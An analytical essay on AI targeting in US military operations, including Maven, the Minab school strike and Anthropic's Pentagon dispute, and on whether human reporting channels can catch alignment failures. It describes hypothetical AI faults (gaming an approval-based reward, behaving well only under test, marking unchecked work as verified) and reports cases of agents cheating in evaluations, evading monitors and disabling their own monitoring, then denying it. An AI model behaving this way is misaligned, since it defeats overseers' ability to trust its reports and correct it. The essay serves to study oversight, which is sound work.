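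*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts how Palantir took Google's place. Palantir's Maven Smart System now brings the program's data together on one screen. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the deputy defense secretary told Pentagon leaders in 2026 that the system would become a program of record, which secures its use across the armed forces. The protesters who wanted Google out of the business of war got their wish for almost seven years, but any who had hoped to slow AI targeting did not. By leaving the project, they also lost a chance to notice its faults.

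Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who built and ran the program, reports that the program's first models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent, and sometimes below 10 percent, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. Low accuracy can mean that software misses real trucks or that it detects trucks that are not there. The second error is more dangerous because it can give an analyst a false target to strike, whereas a missed truck leaves her no worse off than she was without the software.

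Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there. The risks may have been lower for the careers of the people running the trial, but a false detection was as dangerous to a Somali driver as to an Iraqi one.

Manson also revealed that Maven was used in the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. The software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, told NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. Shabibi writes that the US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software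 was correct that there was a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside.

### What the Somalia figures can show

In November 2026 Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, tried to measure what happened after the military introduced Maven in Somalia. According to Manson, the program reached US special forces at Baledogle air base in December 2017. Shabibi compared alleged US strikes in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

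| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths accompanied the rise in strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 to more deaths per strike. The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this increase could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least that wide would still appear more than a quarter of the time.

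Maven may well have increased the number of strikes, since its purpose is to find more targets faster. But the rules for strikes were loosened at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. His administration also let lower-level commanders approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The looser rules applied for only about nine of the 24 months before Maven arrived, so the before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of the rules and the software.

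A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Researchers could also compare places that received the software at different times, but according to Manson it reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in the same month. Shabibi acknowledges these limits, calling it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a sample large enough to support significant conclusions.

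His claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, as its advocates say it did, is better supported. Palantir told him that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the public figures neither support nor refute this. Total deaths would still have risen if the software prevented some while looser rules caused more. An officer with access to the strike records could add the missing data on which strikes used Maven and send the table to an inspector general. That complaint would be far more useful than a general statement that the software is dangerous.

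### The school in Minab

Far more is known about the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, although much of the information comes from anonymous officials. The school was fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that satellite images show a wall appeared between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website, according to Air Force Times. A UN fact-finding mission later concluded that two US cruise missiles hit the school, killing 157 people, including 123 children.

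The press reported the preliminary findings of a US military inquiry within two weeks. According to Gizmodo, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled the school a target and passed that label to Central Command, and investigators did not yet fully understand how the bad information had got through. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and attributed it to a common kind of human mistake. A person familiar with the targeting gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar explanation.

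In July, three sources told CNN that officials had received repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the Minab school strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The people who gave those warnings objected in an ordinary way, by telling their superiors that the data was out of date.

Bloomberg's sources, who had taken part in the internal review, gave AI a larger role, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They said the Maven Smart System had recommended the mislabeled school among its sites for the first day of the war, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Drawing up target lists, which had taken hours in earlier conflicts, now took minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm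 never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions that had reduced the specialists' role.

The accounts from March and October differ in emphasis, but both can be true. AI did not create the mistake, which was in the records long before the software used them. Maven then put the site on a new list that looked recently checked, and reviewers who might have asked for a recent photograph had less time and more confidence in the result. Semafor notes that reviewers who did not compare old satellite images with new ones would have had little reason to doubt the entry. Reviewers with more time might also have missed the error because, as The Decoder reported, the analyst's 2019 note about changes at the site was stored in a tool that was not linked to the target database. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed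 a person had made the final decision. If so, that person approved the list without its main error being visible on the screen.

The warnings also matter legally. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) said that relying on old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. An honest mistake about a target is normally a defense to that charge, but Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the failure to check was so obvious that it would be hard to argue the targeting staff had not at least accepted the risk of hitting civilians. A dated warning in an official's inbox is strong evidence that he knew of the risk. Staff who put doubts in writing may therefore affect who is held responsible for a strike even if they can't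 prevent it.

The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Pentagon has not published what they said. The insiders who spoke to The Washington Post did so anonymously, but veterans have been more open. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Wes Bryant, a retired master sergeant and former policy analyst, said nobody had checked whether the site was still military or had civilians in it. Many of the service members who asked counselors about conscientious objection that spring also mentioned the school.

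Congress has struggled to get answers. More than 120 House Democrats asked on March 12 whether Maven had been used to identify the school. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its report (Associated Press, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July, another group led by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Bloomberg then reported that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections (see also DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). The government had still not publicly admitted to the strike.

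Central Command has tightened its targeting process without waiting for the report and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares new satellite images with old ones could have detected the wall at Minab. But if the checking software reads the same database as the software that recommends targets, both will use the same false entry, and staff will see matching results from two systems.

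### Responsibility without control

Moral injury is the lasting distress people can suffer after taking part in, or witnessing, something that violates their moral beliefs. Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University, told Campbell that it could arise from "nominal responsibility without genuine control" (*Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield*, 2026). An officer who approves a name as a target in 20 seconds is responsible for it on paper, but she has little control over the outcome if she has no time to check the name and no realistic chance of saying no.

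Drone crews faced a different problem, which Kirkpatrick calls a paradox of distance. An operator thousands of miles away may know a target better than most infantry soldiers know the people they shoot at. Kirkpatrick imagines an operator who watches a man plant a bomb in the morning, buy milk in the afternoon and teach his children soccer in the evening, and later helps kill him. Targeting software could remove much of that familiarity, because an analyst working through a ranked list may see each person only as an entry.

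It is unclear whether this would make moral injury more or less common, and Kirkpatrick cautions that nobody has shown that AI increases it. He wants the military to study how particular systems affect the people who use them. One of the Lavender officers gave a reason to think AI might reduce it: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." If more operators feel that way, fewer will suffer moral injury, but fewer may also object. Bryant and Westmoreland spoke out because what they had done troubled them.

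The Army has begun to prepare for the problem. In September 2026 some of its chaplains in Europe and Africa attended a small conference on the moral effects of AI and drone warfare. One topic was the danger that automation leaves troops too little time to think about what they are doing. A chaplain can help an officer afterward, but her commander could do more beforehand by giving her enough time to examine a target and making it clear that she may reject it.

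### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 an AI company, Anthropic, objected to the Pentagon's terms for using its model, Claude. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was already running on classified networks. The company's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's January strategy called for contracts that allowed any lawful use. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the end of that week to agree. Amodei publicly refused two days later.

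Amodei's argument about weapons mostly concerned reliability. He said that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove necessary for national defense but that current models were not reliable enough to run them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability. On surveillance, he argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a complete picture of a person's life, and that the law did not yet account for this capability. He also said that, as far as the company knew, neither limit had interfered with any government mission.

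The Pentagon replied that it did not want to do either of these things, and that the law and its own policies already covered them. It objected to a supplier making the decision. Officials did not want to negotiate individual cases with a company during a war, or find that a model would not work at a critical moment. According to The Washington Post, the two sides had discussed whether Claude could help stop a nuclear missile heading for the United States. A defense official said Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to allow missile defense.

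Each side had reason not to rely on the other. A commander can't plan around software that its maker may withdraw, and voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. But the department can rewrite its own policies, and in June it was ordered to revise the one on autonomous weapons. A limit in a contract would have stayed in place through that revision.

On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Congress wrote the laws behind that label to keep saboteurs and spies out of military systems, and the Pentagon had never applied it to a US company, Gizmodo reported. The label can bar other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. The war with Iran began the next morning, and US forces used Claude in it.

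### OpenAI's agreement and the employees

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement for classified networks. Chief executive Sam Altman said it included the same two principles Anthropic had insisted on, but the published wording on weapons was narrower. It barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but does not always require a person to approve each attack, so this clause by itself might forbid very little.

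OpenAI argued that the agreement was stronger than that sentence suggested. It said the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later revisions would not loosen it. It also said it would run the models on its own cloud service, which would make them hard to build into a weapon, and would keep its own safety controls and cleared staff involved. Altman soon admitted that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy," and the company added clearer language against surveillance of Americans.

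Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to hold to the same limits as Anthropic. Dozens later supported Anthropic in court. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March. She said that surveillance without a judge's oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization deserved more deliberation than they got.

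Their protests achieved less than the 2018 protest. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, and the company agreed to do such work anyway. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract when few people considered military AI an important market. By 2026 its main competitors were all seeking the same business, and the government had just shown how it might treat a company that refused.

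### The courts

Anthropic sued on March 9 and had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, blocking Trump's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticizing it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. She reasoned that if the Pentagon's real concern was the terms of use, it could simply have stopped buying Claude.

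The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8, a panel refused to suspend the second designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm but gave more weight to the government's control over its AI suppliers during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly and scheduled arguments for May. The two rulings left Anthropic free to sell to civilian agencies but shut out of Pentagon contracts. On May 1, before those arguments, the Pentagon expanded the list of companies cleared for its most secret networks.

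### When a company refuses

A company has some advantages over an individual objector. It can't be court-martialed, and it can afford lawyers. Anthropic won an injunction 17 days after it sued, whereas Schwartz spent seven years in court without a trial. A company's refusal also covers every user. The officer in Unit 8200 stopped one strike, but a supplier that withdraws can affect a whole program, at least until a competitor replaces it.

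In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some of the cloud and AI services it provided to an Israeli defense unit, after The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft employees had protested for months, and the company had fired some of them. According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings off the servers, and sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon.

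A company also knows less about how its product is used than the people using it. Microsoft learned about the recordings from a newspaper. Anthropic can write rules about whole categories of use, but it generally can't see a classified target list, so it can't object to a particular building. A company also has weaker authority to decide than a soldier does, because a lieutenant who refuses to shoot at children is applying a law that binds her, while a company that limits lawful uses is applying its own judgment and has customers and investors to consider.

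Protections for a company don't necessarily extend to its employees, either. A Palantir engineer who thinks Maven is misranking targets gains nothing from Anthropic's lawsuit. She has to decide whether to complain under her own name, and her managers may want to keep the contract that Anthropic was willing to lose.

Anthropic's limits would probably not have kept Claude out of the Minab strike. The limit on fully autonomous weapons did not apply because Maven recommended targets and people approved them, and the ban on the surveillance of Americans did not cover Iranian schoolchildren. Only someone who could compare the target list with a recent photograph was in a position to object to the strike.

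## Whether these channels could catch an alignment failure

A recent photograph would have exposed the error at Minab, but an alignment failure may leave nothing so simple to check. An objection can stop a faulty AI system only if someone outside the software can see the fault, recognizes it as a fault, and reports it. The report's recipients must then deal with it in time, and someone with authority over the system must act.

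### Four faults

Some faults are easier to notice, report and fix than others. Suppose a targeting program labels a water tanker as a rocket launcher. An operator with a clear image and half a minute can see the mistake. She can report it with one picture, and her commander can fix it by taking the tanker off the target list.

A wrong objective can be much harder to see. Suppose developers trained a program to rank buildings by rewarding it whenever analysts approved its suggestions. Analysts reject fewer sites when the imagery is old, because no recent picture contradicts the file, so the program learns to favor those sites. It now ranks buildings by how likely analysts are to approve them, instead of by military value, as its users want. Every building on the list still has a plausible file, but the list contains too many sites with old imagery.

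An analyst would miss this because her own list of sites is too short to reveal it. Suppose, for example, that 30 percent of all eligible sites have imagery more than five years old, but 45 percent of the program's top choices do. An analyst who reviews 20 of those choices will typically see nine such sites instead of six. A sound ranking would give her nine or more about one time in nine, so she has little reason to complain. If someone pooled the lists of 20 analysts, about 180 of the 400 sites would have old imagery instead of the expected 120, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a billion times.

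A system may also behave well only during tests. Suppose the radar-hunting munition stays inside its boundary wherever the surroundings resemble a test range, but crosses the boundary elsewhere. The crew in combat would be the first people able to see the fault. If they report it, the program office will probably repeat the tests, and the munition will pass again.

Finally, an AI agent may misreport its own actions. Suppose a unit tells an agent to compare 500 buildings with new imagery overnight. The agent compares 300 and marks all 500 as verified. In the morning the analyst finds a log that looks complete, and she sees no sign of a problem unless another system recorded which images the agent opened.

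The tanker is normally an ordinary malfunction, while the other three faults can be alignment failures. They are harder to catch for different reasons:

| | Misidentified tanker | Skewed ranking | Munition that behaves only on the range | Agent that misreports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | In a clear image | In pooled results | In combat | In records the agent does not write |
| Recognized | Likely, given time | Unlikely for one analyst | Easy to mistake for a glitch | Unlikely while the log looks complete |
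| Reported | With one picture | With statistics | Against a good test record | With a second record, if there is one |
| Handled in time | Before one strike | Before errors accumulate | Before the next launch | Before anyone relies on the log |
| Acted on | Remove the target | Retrain or withdraw the program | Ground a weapon that passed | Recheck all 500 buildings |

### Twenty observers and one screen

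The next set of probabilities is also illustrative and describes no real system. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the fault is visible to the staff. If it is, an observer has a 0.4 chance of recognizing it and, having recognized it, a 0.5 chance of reporting it. There is a 0.6 chance that officials handle a report in time and a 0.5 chance that someone then acts. With one observer, the chance of stopping the fault is:

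0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.018

None of the five numbers looks hopeless, but together they give only 1.8 percent.

Adding observers is the obvious remedy. Suppose 20 people use the same software and judge and report independently of one another. Each has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance of recognizing and reporting a visible fault, so the chance that all 20 fail is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1 percent. But they share the same screen, and what it hides from one of them it hides from all. The chance of visibility therefore counts only once, as do the chances of timely handling and action, which multiply to another 0.3:

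0.3 × (1 − 0.8<sup>20</sup>) × 0.3 ≈ 0.089

The result is 8.9 percent, and it can never pass 9 percent however many people watch. Even a perfect staff would still face a 0.3 chance that the fault is visible and a 0.3 chance that officials respond in time and act. The outcome is better if each observer has a separate 0.3 chance of seeing the fault, for instance because they use different sensors or sources:

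| Observers | All share the same view | Each has an independent view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 8.9% | 21% |
| 100 | 9.0% | 30% |

With 20 observers and a shared view, doubling the staff to 40 adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of catching a failure. Doubling the chance that the failure is visible to 0.6 raises the chance of catching it to almost 18 percent. If officials always handled reports in time and always acted on them, it would rise to almost 30 percent. Recruiting more observers is therefore the least useful of these changes once a unit has a couple of dozen.

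*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. On the illustrative numbers, going from 2,000 observers to 20 barely lowers the chance of stopping a fault if everyone was reading the same screen. If the 2,000 had worked from separate sources, the same cut would lower that chance from 30 percent to 21. A commander who wants to keep that protection should check which sources were lost when the staff was cut.

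The calculation ignores the fact that observers talk to one another. A junior analyst may drop her doubts when a colleague shrugs, which would make 8.9 percent too high. It also ignores the possibility that several reports are harder to dismiss than one, which would make the figure too low.

### What observers can see

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Common practice is to have a second AI model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and to block an action before it does harm.

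Asking an agent what it did is simple but unreliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined tests in which models had to hack into a simulated network, within set rules, to find a hidden string of characters. Every model broke the rules at least some of the time. When researchers asked afterward, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described a forbidden action as permitted, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model.

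Self-reports would be a problem in targeting software too, although the rates from these tests don't transfer, because hacking tests invite rule-breaking more than a list of buildings does. In one test, which a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model tried to reach the institute's own test infrastructure from an outside service. The institute learned of this from a security alert, which the model did not write. An analyst checking the overnight agent's 500 ticks would also need a record the agent did not write, such as the image server's record of which files the agent opened.

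Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which provides another source of evidence, but this evidence is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make models monitorable through AISI's testing of new models before release, and found many of them weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, explains that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, and are better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when a researcher tells them to. In simulated escapes from a restricted environment, they also evaded a monitor more often than earlier models had when it could see only their actions. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated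 actions.

The researchers had instructed the models to do these things, so the results show what models can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use. An earlier study of the same subject, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews and found that existing oversight largely works for today's systems, though it could degrade in more than twenty ways. An inspector general investigating a strange ranking could probably still learn something from a model's written reasoning this year, but might not be able to in three years.

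Tests before fielding are also less informative when a model can recognize them. OpenAI says its newer models often do, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies in a test environment can reveal it to a model, so testers need realistic data, but on a military range the targets are mock-ups, the airspace is clear, and no families live there. Parnas objected to the missile shield partly because nobody could rehearse a full Soviet attack, and testing is harder still when a model can detect the rehearsal. Finding an alignment failure under these conditions would take many varied trials, and the Pentagon's test office has fewer people to oversee them than it had two years ago.

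OpenAI's agents have misbehaved outside tests. By mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, described two in which agents treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be benign persistence with a task but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

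Someone at OpenAI, or someone it dealt with, noticed each of the 19 cases, so a developer that looks for such conduct can find it. The count excludes any cases nobody noticed. A targeting unit on a classified network would probably notice fewer cases, because it has fewer people who know the model and may not keep the records a developer keeps.

### Who notices bad advice

Even a visible fault can go unchallenged if the person looking at it trusts the machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had ten seconds, or seven in some rounds, to identify each pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which could be right or wrong, and had the chance to change their answer.

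People who knew the least about AI switched to its answer about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but too little to see its limits. The figures count every change of mind, including changes to the right answer, so they measure reliance on the AI more than error.

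In the later study, 236 West Point cadets did the same task in May 2025. Kahn and her co-authors compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from the earlier experiment, using the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that wrong AI advice led cadets to adopt a wrong answer in about 8 percent of cases, compared with about 18 percent for the public. Cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, though some cadets may have been confident in their first answer.

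If future officers resist bad advice more than nine times in ten, the illustrative 0.4 for recognition is too pessimistic for a fault that a person can check by eye, such as the misidentified tanker. But participants in these experiments gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. At a targeting desk the recommendation usually comes first, and an operator who has already read "rocket launcher" may look at the image differently. The cadets were also working for a few bonus points in a course, and no commander was waiting for their answer.

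People would have to notice the skewed ranking and the misreporting agent without an alert, since none appears when a ranking drifts toward old imagery or an agent skips 200 buildings. The cadet study tested errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. It could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Its finding that cadets resist bad advice is therefore weak evidence of whether they would notice either fault.

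The cadets' good judgment could even work against them with the munition that behaves as intended only on the test range. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when told it was still in training. That is sensible if the tests show how the system will behave in use. But if the system behaves differently under test, extensive testing doesn't justify the added trust, and the best-trained officers will give it the most weight.

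A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Operators are therefore least prepared to catch the rare errors that remain in good software.

Some operators who appear biased toward an algorithm are following standing procedures that tell them to trust it more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and her co-authors think this explains Lavender better than the reports that Israeli officers had only seconds for each name. They consider those reports probably wrong. On their reading, commanders had decided how much uncertainty to accept. Training operators to be more skeptical would not change such a decision, so someone would have to challenge the commander who made it.

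### Petrov, the Vincennes and the Patriots

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center south of Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. He had minutes to advise his superiors. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Petrov told them it was a false alarm, although he was far from certain.

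Petrov doubted the alarm for reasons that the system's designers had not built into it. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and the system had reported five. He knew the satellite system was new and had gone into service with problems, and the ground radars had picked up nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket exhaust. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep up his log during the alarm.

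All five steps worked that night, under favorable conditions. The fault was a simple misidentification, the ground radars provided an independent view, and Petrov's job was to make this kind of judgment. If the satellites had instead been missing one in five real launches, his screen would not have shown it.

On July 3, 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. The American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and her co-authors treat this as algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the recorded Aegis data showed the plane climbing and sending a civilian signal while crew members told the captain that a fighter was descending toward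 them.

An officer called out that the plane might be a commercial flight. The captain, who had to decide whether to fire, acknowledged the warning, but the ship still fired. He made that decision less than four minutes after the aircraft was reported to him as a threat.

In 2003 Patriot air-defense batteries in Iraq and Kuwait shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23 a battery destroyed a British Tornado after its software classified the jet as a radar-homing missile, killing both crew members. Ten days later Patriots engaged a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated aid and became more dangerous because the organization habitually left the system on its automatic settings.

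Part of the problem was known before the war. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the equipment meant to tell friend from foe had performed very poorly in the war, and that the same weakness had appeared in many training exercises. Observers had recognized the fault and there had been years to address it, yet nobody had pushed through a lasting repair, which puzzled the board.

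Telling crews to distrust their machines would have helped the Patriot operators, but the Vincennes crew would have done better to trust theirs. Petrov had a second source of information that did not depend on the first, which the Patriot crews mostly lacked. Giving operators such a source helps them judge both when to trust a machine and when to doubt it, whereas a warning about automation bias only encourages doubt.

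### Doubts that stay private

An operator who recognizes a fault may still say nothing. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, then an Army officer, surveyed officers at the Army and Navy war colleges about several kinds of AI-assisted warfare. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko 2023) reports that the officers supported and trusted AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight less than a baseline version described without details. When AI directed fighting on the battlefield under machine oversight, the officers supported adopting it more than they trusted it.

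Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare they would rather avoid, because they expect faster targeting to decide a future war. If that is right, an officer who doubts a system may keep it running and never say so. But supporting a weapon in a survey is very different from ignoring a fault in one. An officer can reasonably want a technology adopted while insisting on repairs. The survey also used a convenience sample, so it doesn't represent the force.

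His results give some reason to hope that officers will speak up. More educated respondents tended to trust AI less. In *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024), service members questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a major power, and their trust depended on a system's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and the rules governing it. People who already consider these factors could write a useful report. None of these surveys covered whether they would, or to whom, so there is very little evidence for or against the illustrative 0.5 for reporting.

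Whether these channels catch a failure probably depends more on the kind of fault than on the kind of officer. A lieutenant with a picture of a water tanker can send it as evidence. An analyst who only feels that the list has changed since last month has to tell a superior, who may have supported buying the software, that she can't explain why. Many sensible people in her position would wait for better evidence, but if the ranking is skewed, she won't get any unless somebody pools the lists.

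### Complaint deadlines and strike tempo

A service inspector general now has seven duty days to decide whether a complaint is credible, which may be too slow to catch an alignment failure in wartime targeting. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

The first day of a campaign is usually among the busiest, so suppose, for illustration, that the pace falls to 100 strikes a day and that a skewed ranking causes two wrong strikes in every hundred. If deciding whether to open an investigation takes seven duty days, which normally span at least nine calendar days, the forces would make 900 strikes in those nine days, 18 of them wrong. An intelligence employee who used the "urgent concern" procedure could wait 21 days for the complaint to reach Congress, and at the same rate the forces would make 42 wrong strikes in that time.

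A phone call to the officer running the shift can stop a strike in a minute, but that officer is in the chain of command that relies on the software and may be behind schedule. The channels fast enough to stop a particular strike go through people who have a reason to continue, while more independent reviewers take weeks or months to act. An operator who sees children beside a targeted tanker should call the officer first. She can file a complaint afterward to help prevent the next error.

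A slow complaint can still be worth making if the fault is a lasting one. The Minab entry was wrong for years before the war, so a twelve-month inquiry could have corrected it in time. A skewed ranking may likewise remain in use through several campaigns. Deadlines do the most harm when a fault appears in the middle of a war, after a software update or a change of theater. An AI system is also most likely to meet conditions its developers did not foresee at those times.

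Officials outside the military have also learned of failures late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The breach did little direct harm, but a three-month delay in telling a military customer about a similar fault could last an entire air campaign.

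Staff who sort complaints also face the difficulty that most reports of strange behavior will be about sound systems. Suppose 100 AI systems are in use and two have a wrong objective. If operators report odd behavior in half of the faulty systems and a fifth of the sound ones, they will file one true report and about 20 mistaken ones. An official who dismissed all 21 would be right about 95 percent of the time but would miss a real fault. These numbers are invented, but anyone who relies on vague reports to find a rare fault faces some version of this problem.

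### What operators know

Despite these limits, the existing routes have some value against alignment failures, because operators know things that no test contains. An analyst who has watched one town for six months knows that the tanker comes every morning at seven and that the building with the tall antenna is a radio shop. A developer in Virginia has no data set that includes those facts. Petrov's belief about what a real attack would look like was the same kind of knowledge.

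Operators are also best placed to notice a system that behaves well only under test, because they see what it does in use. Even skilled testers see only how it behaves on the range, so they can't replace a crew that reports where the munition actually went. This is a reason to take such a report seriously even when the test results contradict it, since this fault would produce that contradiction.

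One credible report can also bring in people who see more than the operator does. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task called for. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute then paused its highest-risk tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It was able to resume most of its evaluation work by October 1.

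An inquiry of this kind can exceed the 9 percent ceiling because experts with the raw logs can see more than the screen shows. Suppose that when the fault is hidden, there is still an even chance that one of the 20 observers reports something odd. Suppose also that the probability is 0.6 that officials handle the report in time, 0.4 that experts then find the fault, and 0.5 that someone acts. Since the probability that the fault is hidden is 0.7, the inquiry adds 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points. This raises the total to roughly 13 percent, so most faults would still get through.

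Unlike a targeting unit, AISI had its own experts to investigate the incident and could switch the tests off itself. In the military, the operator who notices the fault, the inspector who receives the complaint, the engineers who understand the model and the commander who can stop using it usually belong to four different organizations, and each may wait for another to act first. AISI also lost little by stopping, whereas a commander who suspends targeting software in a war may put troops at risk.

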